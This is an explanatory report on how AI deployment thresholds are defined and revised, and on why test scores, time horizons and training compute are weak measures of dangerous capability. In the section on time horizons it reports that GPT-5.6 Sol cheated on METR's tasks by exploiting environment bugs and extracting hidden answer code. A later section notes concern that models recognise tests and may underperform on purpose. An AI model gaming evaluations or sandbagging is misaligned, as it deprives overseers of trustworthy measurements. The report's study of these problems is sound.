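# How AI deployment thresholds are set and revised without agreed measures of capability

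## What a deployment threshold is and what can be changed in it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Once a company has trained one, it has to decide who may use it. Deployment means making the model available for use, inside or outside the company. The narrowest form is internal use, where only the company's own staff and software run the model. A company can also give access to a few selected customers, or open the model to the public through an app or an API (a connection that lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers). The widest form is releasing the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can then download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, and the developer cannot take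 them back.

Some AI models might help people make biological weapons or break into critical computer systems, so companies and governments set deployment thresholds in advance. A deployment threshold is a stated line beyond which a model's release is restricted or requires safeguards first.

Whether a rule applies can depend on how a model is deployed. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new model available to a third party, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. It need not publish one for a model it keeps in-house, although large developers must separately describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. In October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for some AI models. According to the ministry's answers to reporters, which the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reproduced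 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign users through an API or an app would not.

### The parts of a threshold

Every threshold has four parts: a measured quantity, a line on that quantity, a consequence for crossing it, and a person or body that decides whether a model has crossed. For a road speed limit, the quantity is speed in kilometres per hour, the line is 50, the consequence is a fine, and a police officer with a radar gun decides. Drivers argue about whether the limit should be 50, but hardly anyone argues about what a kilometre per hour is. With AI models, people also dispute the quantity itself, which makes the other three parts much less firm than they look.

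Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, illustrates the parts of a threshold. The quantity is a model's advanced cyber capability, which federal agencies are to measure with a classified benchmarking process. The line is the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The decision-maker is the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who decides after consulting other officials. The consequence is that the developer can voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

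Governments can publish some of these parts and keep others secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of older export controls on encryption and computing hardware. Officials published the thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept their own assessment methods classified.

A scope threshold determines which models or companies a rule applies to, but doesn't itself limit release. Under California's SB 53, for example, frontier developers that make less than $500 million have to produce only a lighter transparency report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A developer just above that figure has more documents to write, but it may release the same model on the same day. By contrast, OpenAI has promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability until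 it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, which can delay a release (quoted by the research non-profit METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Scope thresholds can still affect release indirectly, because raising one frees smaller developers from any limits the rule contains.

The "covered frontier model" line is harder to classify. Under the order's wording, designation opens a voluntary process and blocks nothing, so the line resembles a scope threshold. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would be worse for them than complying. If she is right, the line works in practice as a deployment threshold.

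### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds into four kinds by the quantity each is based on.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, usually measured as a number of arithmetic operations. Compute serves as a measurable proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable.

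The Forum uses "capability threshold" to mean a model's ability alone, such as the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Safeguards are the response to crossing the threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead defined a capability threshold as a capability together with adequate safeguards, and kept the term "red line" for a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. It warned that neither definition is universally accepted.

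A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the general form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Aviation regulators already set this kind of threshold as an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

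To set an outcome threshold, a developer lists the outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to reach each one, and tests whether its own model would uniquely enable any of the scenarios. Meta's framework takes this approach, and one of its listed outcomes is the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill.

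A single company may use more than one kind of threshold. The Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes a common two-step arrangement. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if it were released without additional safeguards. If so, the developer adds safeguards and then asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable for this particular deployment. Meta, for instance, considers whether it plans a closed deployment, a limited release or open weights, so the same model could pass for one form of deployment but not another.

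### Four ways to revise a threshold

A threshold has four parts, so it can be revised by moving the line, changing the test, changing the consequence, or changing who decides. Any of these changes can make the rule stricter or looser.

Suppose a law forbids developers from releasing a model to the public if it completes 60 or more of 100 hacking tasks, unless a state laboratory has approved its safeguards. The laboratory also runs the test and interprets the result. A company trains a model called Heron, which completes 64 tasks. The company has no approved safeguards, so releasing Heron would be illegal.

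The legislature could raise the threshold from 60 to 70. Heron, at 64, would then be below it, and the company would be allowed to release Heron. This is the most visible kind of revision because the number in the law changes.

Suppose instead that the line stays at 60 and the laboratory changes the test. Answers to some of the tasks have leaked onto the internet, so the laboratory replaces those tasks with new, harder ones. Heron completes 52 tasks on the revised test. Its release is lawful again, but someone reading only the law would see no change, because the line is still 60. The laboratory had a good reason to replace the tasks, but Heron is no less able to hack than it was before.

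If an amendment changes the consequence instead, Heron still scores 64 and still crosses the threshold. A developer whose model crosses it no longer needs approved safeguards, but must publish a report and notify the government 30 days before release. The company does both and releases Heron a month later.

Finally, the legislature could keep the line, the test and the consequence the same but let the developer's own safety committee interpret the results. The committee reviews Heron's 64 successes and decides that in six of them the model exploited a fault in the test software without really breaking into the target. It removes those six, which lowers Heron's score to 58, and the company is allowed to release the model. The state laboratory had counted the same six runs because hackers also exploit software faults.

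Both readings of those six runs are defensible, so it matters who interprets them. If everyone agreed on how to measure hacking ability, changing who decides would seldom change the answer, and a new test would be easy to check against the old one. Without such agreement, changing the decider or the test can loosen or tighten a rule as much as changing the number can, and outsiders will find it harder to spot.

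A threshold can also shift without a revision, depending on the baseline against which a developer measures risk. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, with marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. Suppose the law had measured how much Heron adds to the tools hackers already have. Once a rival published a similar model, Heron would add very little and fall below the threshold, even though neither the law nor Heron had changed. Many releases that each add only a little risk can together add a good deal, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

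### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a common starting point for company thresholds is a voluntary agreement from the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined by February 2025.

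In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a document that states a company's thresholds and what it will do when a model crosses them. The thresholds were to mark the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company would explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close its models were to crossing them. It would continue to develop or deploy a model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

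That last promise is a strong consequence, but the agreement is vague on the other three parts. It does not fix the quantity, since companies may base a threshold on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the deployment context or "other relevant risk factors". The agreement also sets no number. It "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but the signatories agreed on no test. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, with input from governments and outside evaluators "as appropriate". The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change in public, so all four ways of revising a threshold were open to them from the first day.

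According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the summit to develop shared risk thresholds. They did not set any thresholds there. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promise and said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

Compliance has been partial. By December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the twelve frameworks, nine contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions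 for halting a deployment, and eight contained both.

### Who sets thresholds now

Companies still do most of the work of setting thresholds, and under their own frameworks they choose all four parts. Newman, Raman and colleagues objected to this in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), after Google reported that one of its models was nearing a threshold for cyberattack capability. Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it. The 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

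*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that sets their own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose such a risk. A developer that revises its framework therefore changes part of its own legal duty.

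The US federal government used Executive Order 14409 to take control of both the threshold and the decision based on it. It completed the accompanying framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

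The European Union's approach is closer to California's. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying its AI Act must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

China's draft export rules of 16 October 2026 set explicit thresholds. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model trained on "important data" if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, as The Straits Times reported in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The parameter threshold is fixed until the ministry changes it, but the models covered by the ranking can change without a revision, since a model drops out of the top ten when enough others overtake it. The licence requirement was still only a proposal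 in late November, according to the law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but exporters already had to register exports beforehand. For now, they must judge for themselves whether their technology falls under the registration requirement.

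## Why there is no agreed measure of capability

A deployment threshold is meant to prevent harm, but nobody can measure the harm a model will do before people start using it. Evaluators instead score the model on tests, for example by counting how many hacking tasks it completes. To predict harm from this score, they have to infer that the score reflects what the model can do, that people outside the test can get the model to do it, and that this will cause harm. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right. A capable model may score badly because of a fault in the test. A model with excellent scores may be little help to a novice in a laboratory. A model that is very useful to hackers may not increase harm overall if it is even more useful to defenders.

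### From a test score to a capability

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the same model on the same games in September 2026, 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model the task and carries out its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history of a long game. Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but never falling below 96% in the other.

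OpenAI had already found out why the harness matters so much when it tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

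ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The standard one compares models from different companies under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. But the results are easy to mix up. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had put Astra's 99.9% beside a 7.8% for Sol from the standard harness.

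The higher score is usually more relevant to a deployment threshold, since customers will also have the features that produced it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for trying to draw out the most a model can do during a test. Elicitation takes time and money, and a developer's reasons for doing it vary with the test. OpenAI looked for the fault because Sol's scores on a prestigious benchmark seemed puzzlingly low. A company waiting to release a model would welcome a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, so it would have less reason to investigate.

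#### One model and a 40-hour limit

Puzzle scores are hard to relate to anything outside the puzzles. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers proposed a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. This length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the model runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

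To calculate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to human time. In its usual form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. These chances are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

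In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon varied greatly depending on whether METR counted such runs as failures, counted them as successes or left them out.

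Imagine a rule that requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Side of a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

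As with the imaginary Heron's six disputed runs, a cheating run can fairly count as a failure or as evidence of hacking skill. If METR counts it as a failure, nobody learns whether Sol could have done the task honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids the choice but removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The right treatment depends on the rule's purpose, and more testing of the same kind would not settle the question. Statistical uncertainty also remains under either estimate. The interval around 11.3 hours reaches exactly to the threshold, and the interval around 71 hours runs from well below the threshold to more than five years of full-time work.

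The choice also changes how Sol ranks against other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The 270-hour figure would put it far ahead of both. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on Sol's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

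#### Tests that models outgrow

Another problem with a 40-hour limit is that METR's task suite could not reliably show when a model had reached it. METR warns that the suite's results are unreliable above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that models could easily game. By February, METR (2026) was calling even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models already solved most of it.

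Saturation makes the estimates very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

Other tests are no longer hard enough to measure further progress. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Once a model scores 100%, a test cannot distinguish a slightly better successor from a vastly better one. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) described models overtaking hacking benchmarks just before a 1 August deadline for new testing standards in the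 United States.

A harder test leaves more room for scores to rise, but it has its own scale. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, according to OpenAI figures listed by the software developer Simon Willison. Sol had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. If a regulator set a threshold of 50%, both models would be above it on ExploitBench and below it on ExploitGym.

METR replaced part of its task suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to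 design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The older suite consisted of tasks that a computer could mark. Companies can train models most easily on such tasks because the automatic check supplies the training signal. A time horizon measured only on them therefore probably overstates how well a model handles work that calls for judgement.

#### Distances on the scale

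Even a test on which no model is near the top score may not show how far apart two models are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that the difficulty of tasks rises in step with the logarithm of the time they take humans. It found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

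Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that one more point on any benchmark may be a trivial gain in ability or an enormous one, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. Developers can still set thresholds, because a threshold needs only a fixed point on the scale. But the companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to monitor how close their models were to their thresholds. Without a scale of equal steps, a developer whose model is five points short of a threshold cannot tell how much improvement those points represent.

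### From a capability to what people do with it

People who use a model after its release may get more out of it than the developer did, or less.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes ways to achieve "non-model gains", which are improvements in capability that don't come from the model's own training. One way is to use more computation while the model is answering. A technique of this kind brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Such gains are hardest to contain in open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall.

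Another way is to build better tools around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Building such tools is cheap compared with training a model, and others can freely copy a good design once someone has worked it out.

The remaining source of gains is restricted material that the developer never had, such as a government's classified data on software flaws or on dangerous pathogens. These gains are hard to estimate because testers can't get the material either. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

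They conclude that the absolute limit of a model's capability is an "increasingly elusive target", and that developers should instead ask what a particular kind of actor could get out of the model with given resources and time. Evaluators can at least test that, but the result applies only to that kind of actor, and a low score with one month's budget does not rule out a high one with a year's.

#### The trial with 153 novices

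The best public evidence that people get less out of models than test scores suggest comes from a biology laboratory. Leading models had beaten experts on written tests of laboratory planning, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether those models would help beginners do the physical work. They measured uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they already had.

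The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off. Participants in both groups worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

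Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it was, or raising it to more than two and a half times. If a company had set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, this trial could not have shown whether the models reached it.

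The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models did better on cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks pooled together estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

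Chat logs help explain why the expert-level test scores did not carry over. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, which a beginner would have had trouble noticing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial makes it hard to treat a high score on a biology benchmark as proof of large uplift, but it is weaker evidence about newer models or more experienced users. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. A company could hardly run an eight-week trial before every release, and the results would be out of date fairly soon.

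#### Real research tasks

A similar gap appears in software work. By METR's standard method, Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours in June. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

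In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that time-horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do. They do overstate it if people read them as forecasts about ordinary jobs. METR warns against that reading because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work is neither. The company figures have weaknesses too. Success rates roughly doubled or better between March and October, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

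### From use to harm

People can succeed with a model's help without hurting anyone. Google DeepMind used Big Sleep to look for unknown flaws, and a defender who finds one can fix it. Goemans and colleagues also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate system around Anthropic's Claude Code in late 2025 and misused it. In both cases, skilled people built tools around a strong model. The cases differed in who used the model and why, which no test of the model alone can measure.

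The laboratory trial likewise covered only part of the path to harm. It tested whether beginners could complete a model workflow, but not whether someone who wanted to kill people would choose that route or succeed at the many steps that would have to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse were still immature, particularly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software around it.

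A test can even reward behaviour that leaves people worse off. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises a November 2026 post in which Anthropic gave the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would give no help to someone in crisis. Anthropic wants evaluators to measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely. This is a better measure, but it requires evaluators to know what the person would have done without the answer.

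### Why a test of danger is hard to validate

A test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers normally establish this by comparing the test with something else they trust. Doctors can check a new blood test for cancer against tissue samples, and aviation engineers can compare their failure estimates with the record of actual flights.

A test that is supposed to identify models capable of giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon is hard to validate. Evaluators would need several models whose danger they already knew, so that they could check whether the dangerous ones scored higher. But if they had a way of knowing this, they could use it to set the threshold and would hardly need the test. Otherwise, they can only compare the test with another test, which also needs validating.

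Real-world outcomes provide little evidence for measuring capability. Nobody can ethically give volunteers a dangerous pathogen to see what happens, and catastrophic attacks are rare. Even a long period without an attack is ambiguous, because the models may have been incapable, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A threshold set too low could therefore produce the same uneventful record as one set correctly.

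Some of the links between test scores and real harm can be checked independently. Hong and colleagues checked one by watching whether people with access to high-scoring models actually grew cells and assembled DNA. Researchers could measure other links the same way instead of guessing, for instance by giving security professionals a model and a realistic network to attack. Estimating deaths or damage from success in a harmless exercise would still require judgement.

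### Checking several tests against one another

One reply is that no single test has to be perfect. If several flawed tests, built by different people, all place a model below a threshold, the model is probably below it. METR reasoned this way about Sol when its own measurement failed.

Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests fail for separate reasons. Two tests that each miss a dangerous model one time in five will both miss it only one time in 25 if their errors are unrelated. But if both miss it because the same poor harness holds the model back, they will miss it together one time in five, and the second test adds nothing.

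Models performed at or above expert level on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. These benchmarks all tested short tasks on a screen, so their agreement did not show whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. Researchers needed a different kind of study to find that out. The two hacking tests present the opposite problem, because their results differ. Astra scores higher than Sol on both, but how close either model comes to a perfect score depends on the test, and no evidence outside the tests establishes which scale is the better guide to real attacks.

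Cross-checking works better when one of the measurements comes from ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better on the test still generally did better in real use, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they were wrong as absolute figures.

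Several imperfect tests can probably expose a blunder, put models in a rough order, and give some confidence that a model is weak if it fails every test after serious elicitation. They can't show at what score a model becomes dangerous. A company could observe how its models treat warnings in millions of real conversations, but it has no comparable record of attempted bioweapons against which to check its biology scores.

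### What independent evaluators say about their tests

The people who run these tests acknowledge the problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a single model to a system of interacting agents adds new sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". Conrad Stosz of the non-profit Transluce thought it was hard to say at any moment whether the evaluations were sufficient, but counted them among the best evidence available.

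Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If a model did worse on a capability test on purpose, evaluators could not tell from the low score alone that it was capable of more.

Lack of time makes capability even harder to measure. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its public release and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent assessment often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expected the problem to get worse.

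Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis asks readers to treat an evaluation like any other experiment and check what the researchers measured before accepting what they claim.

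Outside evaluators can't always publish everything they find. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on Sol before publication. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information, so METR told the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. In November, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that progress in AI capabilities had roughly doubled in speed, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's warning that the published version omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

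## Training compute as a substitute measure

A capability test can be run only once the model exists, and experts may dispute the result. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, largely avoids both problems. A company can estimate the number before training starts, and two engineers with the same records should get roughly the same answer. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois therefore use it to decide which models their rules cover. But they still have to guess how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute will be.

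### How to count it

The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The count can start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that a single Nvidia A100 running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

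Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the chips average 35% of that speed. Together they perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The company would pass the EU threshold on day 17 and would have to train for about 165 days to reach California's.

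Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover both approaches.

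Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers first pre-train a model on a large amount of text and then improve it with further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and other companies often did it later, so every new version would have needed a new count. But a recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining frontier model*. A model that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning is therefore above California's threshold, but would be below it under Heim and Koessler's method.

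Outsiders have to estimate training compute because many companies no longer publish it. Epoch AI, a research group, sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, just under it.

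### The lines in law

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ | None | Notify the government, report on the security of the weights, share safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
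| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Register, publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as California | Similar to California, plus independent audits | In force from the start of 2027 |

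Under EU law, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and a model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, reproducing the law as it stood in July 2026). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" against the classification (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, these arguments must concern the model's capabilities, so a developer can't avoid the classification by showing that its safeguards are good (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

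President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the threshold remained in use because the states copied it. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces how the state laws converged. The original version of New York's law also required that a model cost at least $100 million in computing, and it covered models derived from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording.

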